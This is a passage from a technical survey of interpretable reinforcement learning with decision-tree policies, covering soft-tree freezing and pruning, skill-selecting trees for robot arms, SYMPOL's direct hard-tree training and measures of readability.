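| Falls from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85 | 91.80 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 meant that freezing the tree reduced its score by only 0.05 percentage points. It also slightly improved the soft tree. Starting at 0.01 worked badly because most branches were already too firm for gradient descent to move them much. A neural network of similar size scored 97.80%, six points more than the frozen tree, and nearly all of that gap existed before freezing.

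A frozen tree with 63 oblique splits is still hard to read, so there has to be a way to make it smaller.

### Preparing the tree for pruning

During training, Moayyedi and Yang add a penalty on the size of the nodes' weights, known as L1 regularisation:

penalty = λ · Σ |w|

The sum covers every weight at every decision node, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so a weight stays nonzero only if it improves the policy enough to offset the penalty. The sum leaves out the biases because they serve as thresholds.

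If only one weight remains at a node, the node splits on a single feature. If none remains, the sign of the bias alone determines the branch, so every state takes the same branch and the node can be removed. Smaller weights also make a soft node's split less sharp, which by itself would make freezing more harmful, but the falling temperature counteracts this.

Once the tree is frozen, a program prunes it in three steps. It first removes nodes with negligible weights. It then uses linear programming to look for paths that no input can follow, such as one that requires x₁ + x₂ to be above 5 and later at most 0. Finally, where both branches of a node lead to leaves with the same action, it replaces the node with one leaf. This method starts with too many nodes and removes the extras, whereas the heat-pump method avoids adding them.

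The second step should remove only unreachable branches, so it should never change a decision. But the procedure printed in the paper has an error. When it checks a right-hand branch, it reverses the tests higher up the path as well as the current one. Suppose a state has to pass "x > 0.5" and then "x > 0.8". The printed procedure would look for an x that is at most 0.5 and at least 0.8, find none, and delete a branch that a state with x = 0.9 can reach. The actual program may be correct. Comparing the bridge tree's decisions before and after this step would show whether it is, but Moayyedi and Yang report no such comparison.

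### From 1,023 nodes to one

The table shows the average cost per foot of girder over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Policy | Average cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,540.66 | 640.41 |
| Soft tree | 1,577.03 | 696.20 |
| Frozen and pruned tree | 1,594.28 | 729.60 |

The soft tree's costs were 2.4% higher than the network's. Freezing and pruning it into a readable tree raised costs another 1.1%, to 3.5% above the network's. Costs depend heavily on a bridge's starting condition. If each policy faced its own random set of bridges, chance could easily explain the 17-unit gap between the soft and pruned trees, and even the 54-unit gap between the pruned tree and the network would not be clear evidence of a difference. The paper gives no cost for the frozen tree before pruning, so the effects of freezing and pruning can't be separated.

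These figures are for a λ of 0.01. Reducing λ to 0.001 barely changed the soft tree's cost, but raising it to 0.1 more than doubled the cost, to 3,754.33.

After pruning, only one of the 1,023 decision nodes was left:

repair if 5.72 · s₁ − 0.663 · s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0; otherwise, do maintenance

Even this single oblique split is easy to misread. If 60% of the girders are in condition 1 and 40% are in condition 2, the sum is 3.43 − 0.27 − 3.88 = −0.71, so the policy calls for repair, although Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when condition 1 is more common than condition 2.

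Because the proportions add up to 1, s₂ can move the threshold for s₁ only between 0.68 and 0.71, so the rule is roughly to repair whenever less than about 70% of the girders are in condition 1. A split on s₁ alone would give almost the same policy, so the oblique splits that freezing preserves add little to this bridge policy.

An engineer can also question the rule. It always recommends some action, even for a new bridge, because the simulation assumes that cheap yearly maintenance reduces the annual chance of leaving condition 1 from 6.19% to 1%. The printed probabilities for maintained girders in condition 2 add up to 1.135, presumably because 0.15 should be 0.015. With that correction, the policy would maintain a new girder for about 50 years before its first repair. A bridge owner who finds this implausible can check the assumed effect of maintenance.

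The rule is also easy to edit. If an agency has to rehabilitate any bridge with more than 10% of its girders in condition 4, it can add this test above the existing node. On 1,000 new episodes, the extra test lowered the average cost from 1,590.86 to 1,560.96, though a difference this small could be chance. The edit took one line, and nobody could make it in a neural network by changing a single weight.

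Two conventional methods did clearly worse in the same test. One used dynamic programming, which finds the best action by calculating backwards from future costs. It treated all of a bridge's girders as if they were in whichever condition was most common, so it ignored much of the inspection data, and its average cost was 2,133.42. The other used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to choose thresholds on a measure of structural reliability, and its cost was 1,758.91.

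Neither method searched for the best threshold on s₁ alone, the obvious comparison for the final rule. Such a search might have found an equally good policy without reinforcement learning. The bridge study shows that a large soft tree can shrink to a readable rule with little loss of performance when a simple rule is good enough, but not what would happen if a good policy needed dozens of nodes.

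### Three routes to a readable tree

| | Battery (*Distill2Explain*) | Heat pump | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | copies a DQN | copies a DQN, one node at a time | PPO |
| What limits the size | fixed depth | fixed number of nodes | weight penalty and pruning |
| Test at a readable node | one variable | one variable | weighted sum |
| Decision nodes | 3 or 7 | 3 to 31 | 1 |
| Compared with the network | about 5% higher cost | similar reward with enough nodes | 3.5% higher cost |

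The battery and heat-pump trees are easier to read node by node, since anyone can check whether the outdoor temperature is below a threshold. The bridge method preserves the policy better during conversion, but reading its nodes may require arithmetic. The methods could be combined, for example by training a battery tree with a weight penalty. Each node might then rely on one variable before discretisation, so deleting the others would harm the policy less.

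Two of the three trees started as copies, but this matters less than it did for Mario if a company installs the hard tree itself as the controller. The company then has to decide whether being able to inspect the controller is worth a slightly higher bill. The smaller tree may also run on cheaper hardware, though the savings are smaller than its parameter count suggests. Gokhale and colleagues describe their trees as about 200 times smaller than the network, but the stored files are only three to six times smaller, at 4 and 7 KB compared with 22 KB.

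None of the three studies tested its trees with users or on real equipment. The battery simulation used recorded demand and solar output from a real house, but Gokhale and colleagues leave a user trial and installation in homes to future work. The heat pump was also simulated. Moayyedi and Yang warn that their policy depends on assumed costs and deterioration rates, which bridge owners should check thoroughly before using the policy.

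Hard trees trained without gradient descent have already been tested outside simulation. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024), a search algorithm tried a million tree-based controllers in simulation, using three months of data. The researchers then tested the best ones in a real-world experiment, with one tree for each house's battery and another for its car charger.

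## Choosing among learned skills in robot manipulation

The battery, heat-pump and bridge controllers each choose from five actions. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen for testing robot learning, the agent instead sends a robot arm nine numbers at every time step, and each can take any value within a range. Allowing only three values per number would still give 3⁹, or 19,683, possible commands. A hard tree usually stores one fixed action at each leaf, so it would need a huge number of leaves to move the arm smoothly, unless each leaf held a formula instead. An episode lasts 280 steps, and the agent earns a reward only when it finishes a subtask, such as opening the microwave.

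*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the soft tree's task by having it pick one of 16 learned skills, each lasting ten time steps. A neural network then turns the chosen skill into motor commands. People can read the tree but not the network that moves the arm.

### Turning recordings into a numbered list

The skills come from recordings of the arm at work. The kitchen dataset has 601 recordings, and each completes at most three subtasks. Wen and colleagues cut them into segments of ten steps and trained two neural networks and a table together. The first network, the encoder, compresses a segment's states and actions into a short list of numbers, z. The table, called a codebook, holds 16 lists of the same length, e₁ to e₁₆. The method replaces z with the nearest entry:

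k = the j that minimises ‖z − e_j‖

The second network, the decoder, takes this entry and the current state and predicts the recorded action at each of the ten steps. The rounding technique comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017).

Suppose z is (0.9, 0.2) and two of the entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distances from z are 0.22 and 1.20, so the segment becomes an example of the first skill. The decoder receives (1, 0) instead of z, so any remaining detail has to come from the state. Training reduces the decoder's errors and moves z and its chosen entry closer together, so that rounding loses less information.

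The decoder takes the state as input at every step, so the same skill can produce different movements. Skill 5, for example, may move the arm one way near the kettle and another way near the light switch.

### Choosing a skill every ten steps

After this stage, the decoder serves as the low-level policy and the soft tree as the high-level one. Every ten steps, the tree computes a probability for each skill from the 60 numbers that describe the state. The agent samples a skill from these probabilities, looks up that skill's entry in the codebook, and lets the decoder control the arm for the next ten steps. The tree has depth 6, which gives it 4,867 parameters by the usual formula.

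An episode contains 28 choices, so there are about 5 × 10³³ possible sequences of skills, and an agent choosing at random would rarely earn any reward. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second soft tree, the skill prior, to predict which skill the recordings use in a given state. The policy tree starts with the prior's weights. Training penalizes it for moving away from the prior's predictions and adjusts the penalty's strength automatically. The penalty has the same formula as the gap between leaf and network in the heat-pump study. The idea of a skill prior comes from *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020), which introduced the SPiRL agent. In that paper's experiments, agents with learned skills but no prior failed to reach good performance.

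The decoder stays fixed while the policy learns, but the codebook entries keep changing. Skill 5 may therefore behave differently at the end of training than at the start, so anyone describing it has to test the final version.

### Simplifying the tree by copying it

Because the usual discretisation of a soft tree often hurts performance, Wen and colleagues instead use CART to fit a new hard tree to the states and chosen skills from 1,000 recorded episodes of the trained agent. CART selects the variables and thresholds afresh, so the new tree's nodes need not match those of the soft tree. With 64 leaves, the new tree contains at most 190 numbers: 63 variables, 63 thresholds and 64 skills. In a second version, they discard the less successful episodes before fitting the tree.

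They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Kitchen A, the robot opens the microwave, moves the kettle, turns on a burner and switches on the light. Kitchen B replaces the kettle and burner with two cabinets, and is harder because the recordings rarely show transitions between those subtasks. In CALVIN, the arm opens a drawer, turns on a bulb, moves a slider and turns on an LED. In Office, it puts objects into containers. The table shows the average number of completed subtasks.

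| Method | Leaves | Kitchen A | Kitchen B | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL: neural network, continuous skills | – | 3.08 ± 0.46 | 2.82 ± 1.08 | 2.80 ± 1.42 | 1.48 ± 0.96 |
| Neural network, numbered skills | – | 2.97 ± 0.41 | 2.04 ± 0.85 | 2.10 ± 0.81 | 1.69 ± 0.64 |
| Neural network, no skills | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Hard tree copied from SPiRL | 949–998 | 2.11 ± 0.92 | 1.16 ± 0.78 | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 0.00 |
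| Soft tree | 64 | 2.90 ± 0.42 | 2.58 ± 0.80 | 1.90 ± 0.90 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hard copy of the soft tree | 64 | 3.06 ± 0.65 | 2.52 ± 0.82 | 2.42 ± 0.49 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hard copy, better episodes only | 64 | 3.25 ± 0.70 | 2.62 ± 0.76 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |

The second row is the fairest comparison for the soft tree, because that network also chooses from a numbered list of skills. The tree did better on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two, so choosing skills with a tree seems to reduce performance little, if at all. Without skills, a neural network also failed almost completely at these tasks, even though it imitated the recordings before learning from rewards.

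### Why the simpler tree scored higher

Simplifying a soft tree into a hard one usually lowers return, but here it lowered the average on only one task, by 0.06 subtasks. On CALVIN, the hard copy completed half a subtask more than the soft tree, and discarding poor episodes from the copy's training data added another 0.58. One possible reason is that the soft tree samples its skills at random, while the hard tree always picks the skill that was most common at a leaf. If the soft tree picks a good skill 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, its copy can pick the good one every time. The filtered copy also learns mainly from episodes that went well.

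The neural networks had neither advantage, since the comparison doesn't include a network trained to imitate SPiRL's better episodes. Wen and colleagues did filter the data for the hard tree copied from SPiRL, and write that this tree "also benefits from data cleaning". But its score fell from 2.11 to 1.32 on Kitchen A and stayed at zero on Office. It rose by 0.04 on Kitchen B and 0.47 on CALVIN.

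The filter's strictness is also unclear. The published paper describes keeping Kitchen and CALVIN episodes with at least two completed subtasks, while the preprint, *SkillTree* (2024), specifies more than two. The ± figures appear to be spreads across episodes, because one completed subtask in 100 episodes would give exactly 0.01 ± 0.10. If so, the soft tree's 2.90 ± 0.42 on Kitchen A means at most about 5% of its episodes ended with fewer than two subtasks. The looser filter would therefore have removed almost no episodes there and could hardly explain the rise from 3.06 to 3.25.

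On CALVIN, the best tree averaged 3.00 ± 0.00, which means it completed exactly three of the four subtasks every time and apparently never turned on the LED. SPiRL averaged only 2.80 ± 1.42, but those figures are possible only if it finished all four subtasks in at least 36% of episodes, so it would be the better choice for someone who needed all four done.

### Reading the seven-node tree

A tree with 63 nodes is still a lot to read, so Wen and colleagues drew a smaller one for Kitchen A. It has depth 3, with seven single-feature splits and up to eight leaves. It completed 3.03 subtasks on average, 0.22 fewer than the best 64-leaf tree and about the same as SPiRL.

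The seven splits use only five of the 60 inputs. Four splits test object positions and three test the arm's joint positions. One of the object splits tests whether "qpos_obj_10" is at most 0.01. To understand this split, a reader has to know which object the variable describes and what its values mean. Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, the simulator's documentation, lists a goal value for each subtask, such as 0.37 for opening the sliding cabinet. If the variable described the cabinet's door, the split would separate a closed door from one that had begun to open.

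Splits on the arm are harder to interpret. Few people can picture a joint at 2.06, and because the tree has no memory, it may be using the joint to infer which subtask the arm has just been doing. Wen and colleagues point out that the tree ignores the last 30 inputs, which are task parameters that don't depend on the state. But if those inputs never change during the task, no tree could use them.

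They also plotted the skills chosen during one successful episode. The agent often picked the same skill several times in a row while it worked on a subtask, then switched. A reader can find the exact condition in the tree that caused a switch, which isn't possible with SPiRL's network. But the leaf reached after the switch contains only the number of a skill.

### Finding out what a skill does

To interpret the skills' codebook values, Wen and colleagues ran the arm with one skill at a time, without letting the tree switch. Their heat map shows how often each of the 16 skills completed each of seven kitchen subtasks. Most people would find a description such as "this skill usually opens the microwave" more useful than a list of codebook values.

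But Wen and colleagues report that each skill can complete different subtasks "with varying focus", so a reader who knows which skill is running may still not know what the arm will do. Running a skill alone also puts it in unusual situations. For example, a skill that turns the burner knob only after the kettle is out of the way would look useless if the kettle never moved. In normal use, the tree can also switch skills after ten steps, so a skill might contribute by moving the arm into position without finishing a subtask itself.

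Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the heat map helps people predict the agent's behaviour. They could have shown people a state and the chosen skill, and asked which object the arm would move next. A simpler check, without participants, would be to take each skill's most common subtask from the heat map and count how often the arm was working on that subtask when the tree chose the skill.

The descriptions also apply to only one trained agent, because the skill numbers are arbitrary and a second training run could divide the same movements into different skills. A reader would have to match the skills in two trees before comparing them, which isn't necessary when the leaves contain actions such as "push left".

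The size of the tree is a poor guide to how much of the agent's behavior it explains. If the codebook had only one entry, the tree would need no splits and would be easy to read, but the decoder would make every decision. With 16 skills, the tree chooses among them, but the decoder also receives the state and may make further choices within a skill. Replacing the tree's choices with random ones and keeping the same decoder would show how much of the performance depends on the tree.

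The preprint acknowledges that the low-level policy "still lacks explainability" because it relies on neural networks. The published version drops that sentence and lists only two limitations, image inputs and the need for a suitable set of recordings.

The skills might be easier to name if segments began and ended where movements do, since a ten-step segment can contain the end of one movement and the beginning of another. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) look for natural breaks in recordings from the same kitchen. They label each recording with its overall task and place possible boundaries where a model's reconstruction error suddenly rises. They then merge neighbouring segments that fall into the same cluster. They report that the resulting skills match human intuition, but the skills are consistent partly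 because the method forces all recordings of a task into the same sequence of skills.

### Giving names to the inputs and the skills

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier *SkillTree*, avoids the naming problem by starting with skills that already have names. It uses a real robot arm with a library of skills such as "close the microwave", each with a separately trained controller. A hard tree, trained on expert sequences rather than rewards, picks the skill. Its splits test named concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", instead of joint positions.

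A neural network estimates each concept from a camera image as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on selected frames in which GPT-5.1, a model that can interpret images, had labeled each concept as true or false. The robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 after training.

In one example, the robot's task is to heat bread. The bread is already in the microwave, so the robot should close the door. The network gives "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, but the tree's threshold is 0.578. The tree therefore treats the bread as outside and picks "open the microwave". When the researchers change this one value to 1, the tree picks "close the microwave". This shows that the tree's rule was sound and the error was in the network's estimate from the image, which a reader could not have learned from a leaf labelled only "skill 7".

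The concept names can still be misleading. A value of 0.555 would normally suggest that the bread is probably inside, but the tree treats it as a no. In another example, the threshold for "cabinet door open" is 0.29, so a value of 0.30 counts as a yes. Training also rewards concept values that help predict the right skill. This can make the values match their names less closely, and the researchers warn that it can distort the concepts. Increasing the weight of this objective from 0 to 1 raised the score on a coffee-making task from 44% to 80%, but lowered the score on a task with cola from 90% to 75%.

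These scores are completion rates, the share of the skill sequence that the tree gets right before its first mistake. In the main comparison, where the tree also received the concept values from its previous decision, it scored 95% on storing food, 85% on heating bread, 95% on the cola task and 37% on making coffee. Without those earlier values, it scored only 36% on heating bread, because the robot opens and closes the microwave twice and a single picture may not show which stage it has reached. The added memory is readable because each remembered value belongs to a named concept.

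A completion rate measures only how well the tree chooses skills. If the tree chose the wrong skill during a test, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot perform the correct one before continuing. They report that their controllers can succeed more than 90% of the time. If each skill succeeded exactly 90% of the time and failures were independent, a robot that made all 11 choices correctly would finish making the coffee only 31% of the time, and inspecting the tree would not explain any of the failures.

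## Training hard trees from the start instead

Wen and colleagues had to fit a second, hard tree to their soft one to get something people could read. Most of the earlier studies also ended by converting the soft tree to a hard one, which ruined the policy on tasks such as Lunar Lander. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this step with SYMPOL ("symbolic tree-based on-policy" reinforcement learning), which trains a hard tree with single-feature splits throughout. If SYMPOL works as well as they claim, there is little reason to train a soft tree that people will read only after it is discretised.

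### Rounding forwards, smoothing backwards

Gradient descent can't train a hard tree directly, because moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the tree's output. SYMPOL gets around this by using one function to act and a slightly different one to compute gradients.

Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input variable. When the agent acts, the node picks the variable k with the highest score and computes

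b = round(σ(x_k − τ_k))

where τ_k is that variable's threshold. The sigmoid is above one half exactly when x_k is greater than τ_k, so b is 1 if the state passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. The state follows a single path to a single leaf.

When training calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding and treats the node's output as p = σ(x_k − τ_k). This trick is called a straight-through operator. Take the earlier example of a node with a threshold of 0.02 and a pole angle of 0.05. Here p is 0.507, which rounds to 1. The true derivative with respect to the threshold is zero, but training uses

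−p(1 − p) · (L − R) ≈ −0.25 · (L − R)

where L is the output of the branch the state took and R is the output of the other branch. If R would have been better, the threshold rises. Once it passes 0.05, the state switches branches.

This is the soft tree's formula with β = 1, but L and R come from hard subtrees. Each state also updates only the nodes on its path and the leaf it reaches, whereas in a soft tree every state affects every node at least slightly.

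The estimate is crude. In cart-pole, the pole's angle stays within about 0.21 radians of upright, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.24 and 0.25 unless somebody rescales the inputs. A state far from the threshold therefore moves the threshold almost as much as a nearby state does, although only the nearby state is about to change branches.

Training chooses the variables with the same trick, using only the highest-scoring variable to act but letting gradients adjust the scores. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton concedes that these gradients can be uninformative. At best they indicate whether the current variable suits the node, not which variable to try next, so finding a good one often takes trial and error. SYMPOL keeps the scores small by shrinking them a little at each update, which makes it easier for another variable to become the highest-scoring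 one.

Discretisation removes variables from the tree's nodes after training, when the other nodes can no longer adapt. In SYMPOL, a node that tests only the pole's angle already does so during training, so if that test isn't enough to balance the pole, another node can learn to test the angular velocity.

The extra scores and thresholds make the model larger during training than the hard tree that people read. A depth-7 tree for Lunar Lander trains 2,544 parameters, but the hard tree they define at any moment needs only 382. According to the thesis, trees deeper than 10 levels are difficult to train because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth.

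### Keeping the tree stable

As in the heat-pump study, training can become unstable when a split near the root moves. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by increasing the amount of experience collected before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increasing the batch size at the same rate. Early updates are frequent and noisy, which helps the tree explore, and later ones are steadier.

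Marton and colleagues train with PPO and, like Ding and colleagues, use an ordinary neural network, called the critic, to estimate future reward during training. When they gave the critic the same tree architecture as the policy, the average return fell from 500 to 136 on cart-pole and from −323 to −1,219 on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing up an arm and hold it upright. Keeping the batch size fixed also lowered the return on Lunar Lander from −57 to −321.

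### Returns before and after conversion

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with neural networks, soft trees, discretised soft trees, and hard trees trained to copy the networks. They trained each kind of model five times for a million time steps and tested each resulting model on five episodes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the trained model's return on validation episodes, and the second is the test return of the model that people would use or read. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. In this version of Mountain Car, the agent chooses how hard to accelerate.

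| Method | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 → 500 | −79 → −80 | −9 → −57 | 87 → 94 | −305 → −323 |
| Soft tree | 500 → 500 | −89 → −77 | −91 → −124 | −4 → −4 | −295 → −310 |
| Discretised soft tree | 500 → 128 | −89 → −205 | −91 → −221 | −4 → −10 | −295 → −1,343 |
| Hard copy of network, depth 5 | 500 → 446 | −71 → −97 | 256 → −197 | 95 → 97 | −169 → −1,251 |
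| Hard copy of network, depth 8 | 500 → 476 | −71 → −75 | 256 → −150 | 95 → 96 | −169 → −854 |
| Neural network | 500 → 500 | −71 → −72 | 256 → 241 | 95 → 95 | −169 → −191 |

SYMPOL clearly beat the other readable trees on Lunar Lander and Pendulum, and it was the only one with a perfect score on cart-pole. The copies did about as well on Acrobot and Mountain Car. SYMPOL even beat the soft tree on Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, although a soft tree can combine variables far more freely. The soft tree's −4 on Mountain Car means it never learned the task, so discretising it could hardly lower its score.

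But SYMPOL's Lunar Lander agent can't land reliably. It scored −57, while the neural network scored 241. A score of 200 usually counts as solving the task. Marton and colleagues accept that their method may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships, where a good action often depends on several variables at once.

They also tested five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent sees only a 3 by 3 block of cells, and its inputs are the contents of each cell. A return close to 1 means it reached the goal quickly.

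| Method | Empty room, random start | Key and door | Lava gap, small | Lava gap, large | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.939 |
| Soft tree | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.839 | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| Discretised soft tree | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.262 | 0.381 | 0.932 |
| Hard copy, depth 5 | 0.583 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.458 | 0.952 |
| Hard copy, depth 8 | 0.845 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
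| Neural network | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.760 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL lost almost no performance on these tasks. A tree with single-feature splits suits them because a test such as "is there lava in front?" involves only one variable. SYMPOL beat the network on the larger lava task but scored slightly below most of the other methods on DistShift.

### What the information-loss figures measure

Marton and colleagues summarise the loss from conversion with Cohen's d:

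d = (mean return when trained − mean return when read) / typical spread of the returns

By convention, a Cohen's d above 0.8 is a large effect. Averaged over the five control tasks, d was 3.13 for discretised soft trees, 3.45 for copies of depth 5 and 2.53 for copies of depth 8. It was −0.02 for SYMPOL, 0.04 for soft trees and 0.31 for networks.

SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because its positive and negative values cancel out. They range from −1.04 on Mountain Car, where the test return was higher than the validation return, to 0.47 on Pendulum. SYMPOL, the soft tree and the network are each tested in the same form in which they were trained, so their true information loss is zero by design and these values reflect something else. For example, the network has a d of 1.20 on Pendulum, a "large" loss, because it did worse on the test episodes than on the validation episodes.

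Dividing by the spread can also make a smaller drop look larger. On cart-pole, the depth-5 copies lost 54 points and the depth-8 copies lost 24, but d was 0.63 at depth 5 and 1.21 at depth 8. The returns are easier to interpret, and they clearly show that the conversions greatly reduced performance on Pendulum and Lunar Lander.

A method can have no information loss and still perform badly. SYMPOL scored 298 points less than the network on Lunar Lander, but none of this gap counts as information loss because SYMPOL never had the better policy. The copies have a large loss partly because they started from a very good network. Training a hard tree directly guarantees that the tree people read is the agent's real policy. Restricting that policy to a small tree with single-feature splits still hurts performance, and on Lunar Lander it does so during training rather than when a network is copied.

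### How strong the rival trees were

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with their own versions of the other methods, some of which did much worse than the originals. On cart-pole, Silva and colleagues' discretised tree scored 499.5, while Marton and colleagues' version scored 128. On Lunar Lander, Silva and colleagues' soft tree scored 97.9 before discretisation and −88 after it, while Marton and colleagues' version scored −124 before and −221 after. The two sets of experiments used different training settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, SYMPOL's lead on Lunar Lander, where it scored −57, looks much smaller against the original discretised tree than against Marton and colleagues' version.

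The soft trees weren't exact reproductions either. Marton and colleagues replaced two of their functions with alternatives that favour fewer variables at each node, which they describe as an improvement. They also tuned the settings for the soft tree's return before discretisation, not after. On three of the five control tasks, this led to a temperature of 1, the softest option. The comparison doesn't include gradually lowering the temperature, which made freezing nearly harmless in the bridge study, although that method produces oblique splits.

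The copied trees learned from 25 recorded episodes, or about 12,500 states, less than a tenth as many as Dahlin and colleagues used. Marton and colleagues also tried VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. At the same depths, VIPER did about as well as their simpler copies, scoring −200 and −169 on Lunar Lander.

Later trees copied from networks did far better. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a preprint still under revision, allowed copied trees up to 1,024 leaves. On Lunar Lander, one tree scored 233, compared with 149 for the network it was copied from. On Pendulum, another scored −207.

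A tree of that size is too large for a person to understand, so Ringer and Tokic pruned it. Their method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least-visited ones, and runs the agent again to check that the return hasn't fallen too far. On the version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, a tree pruned to 32 leaves still had an average return of 206, compared with 236 before pruning. A depth-5 tree can also have up to 32 leaves, but they must be spread more evenly across its branches.

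The return didn't fall smoothly as the tree shrank. It was 138 with 116 leaves, lower than with 32, and it varied widely between episodes, so the best score in such a series may be partly luck. Even so, a small copied tree can probably do better than −197, and the results suggest that copying and then pruning can outperform direct training on this task.

### Size and speed

SYMPOL's trees start with a depth of 7, or 255 nodes including the leaves. A program then removes tests whose outcome is certain because an earlier test determines it or because the threshold lies outside the variable's range. An average of 50.5 nodes remained on the control tasks, ranging from 23.4 on Mountain Car to 78.6 on Acrobot. The copies averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. The discretised soft trees averaged 16.5 nodes but performed worst.

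The Mountain Car tree accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car swings higher each time. The car's position mainly determines how hard it accelerates. One of the larger cart-pole trees has 59 nodes and is much harder to understand than the Mountain Car tree, though its upper nodes mostly test the pole's angle and angular velocity. Many of the lower nodes test the cart's position, which Marton and colleagues say the agent doesn't need for a perfect score.

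Training SYMPOL takes hardly any longer than training the other models. On the four control tasks with fast simulators, a million time steps took an average of 29 seconds for SYMPOL, 27 for a soft tree and 24 for a neural network. On Lunar Lander, all three took close to 400 seconds because the simulator is slow. Searching for good settings took another 60 trials per method.

### An agent that learned to follow the wall

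DistShift, the last of the MiniGrid tasks, is designed to detect agents that learn the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, so an agent can get a high return by memorising a route without learning to look for the goal.

SYMPOL's agent solved the task, but its tree showed that the rules didn't make it go to the goal. They kept an empty cell on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and in one room it walked straight past the goal.

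They then retrained it in rooms where the goal and lava moved around. The new tree has seven tests, several of which check for the goal. The paper shows the agent reaching the goal in example rooms but doesn't give a success rate.

Reading the retrained tree also reveals weaknesses. If there is a wall two cells ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, and the cell on the agent's right contains no lava, the tree moves the agent forward without checking for lava directly in front of it. The tree also turns the agent left at walls when the agent detects no goal nearby, so in a large empty room the agent could circle near the edge and never see a goal in the middle. A programmer could test both cases in a few minutes, but would be unlikely to think of them from the returns alone.

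Marton and colleagues argue that a copied tree couldn't support this kind of check, because copying loses information and people might not be reading the real policy. This argument is weak for this task, where the copies matched the network's return, but it holds for states outside the training rooms. A copy can match the network everywhere the network has been and still differ from it once the goal moves, which is when the answer matters. A SYMPOL tree is itself the agent, so this mismatch can't occur.

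The case study doesn't show how easily other people would notice the problem. Marton and colleagues chose a task known to cause misgeneralisation and inspected the tree themselves. A better test would be to give readers several trees, only some of them faulty, and ask them which agents would fail in a new room.

### Two other routes to a hard tree

Paleja and colleagues had already trained trees with hard, single-feature splits in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their interpretable continuous control trees store a short formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. A leaf might set the steering angle to a multiple of the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Paleja and colleagues report that in simulated driving the trees matched the other methods or beat them by up to 33%, with hundreds of times fewer parameters than neural networks.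 In the 2023 version, users also rated the trees as easier to work through and more interpretable than networks. Networks are easy to beat on interpretability, as they were in Silva and colleagues' study, and the ratings don't show whether the formulas make a tree harder to read than fixed actions would.

DTPO, the method in Vos and Verwer's *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a hard tree without passing gradients through it. It calculates how the action probabilities in each visited state should change, then fits a new hard tree to the changed probabilities with a standard tree-building algorithm. It repeats this 1,500 times, with 10,000 new time steps each time, and finally keeps only the most probable action at each leaf. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO averaged 494 on cart-pole, about the same as a network trained with PPO, while VIPER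 averaged 367. On a version of Pendulum with two actions, VIPER did much better, scoring −207 against DTPO's −628. Neither was better overall. VIPER did well when the network it copied had learned the task and failed when it hadn't. Vos and Verwer also found that four leaves are enough for a nearly perfect cart-pole policy, whereas SYMPOL's cart-pole trees averaged about 20, so removing redundant tests clearly doesn't make a tree as small as it could be.

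### Measuring readability without readers

These researchers all count nodes, leaves or parameters and assume that a policy with fewer of them is easier to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* examines this assumption by comparing different kinds of policy on two measures that don't require human participants. The first is the time a computer takes to choose one action, which stands in for the work a person would do to follow one decision. The second is the size in bytes of the policy written as a program, which stands in for the work of reading all of it.

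Both measures would be misleading if the programs used software libraries. A library can multiply thousands of numbers in one short command, so a large network can look as simple as a small one. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores regardless of size.

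One study trained about 40,000 small policies to copy expert networks on standard control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, trees with single-feature splits, trees with oblique splits, and networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by the time needed for one action, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size. A deep tree takes a long time to read in full, even though each decision uses only one path.

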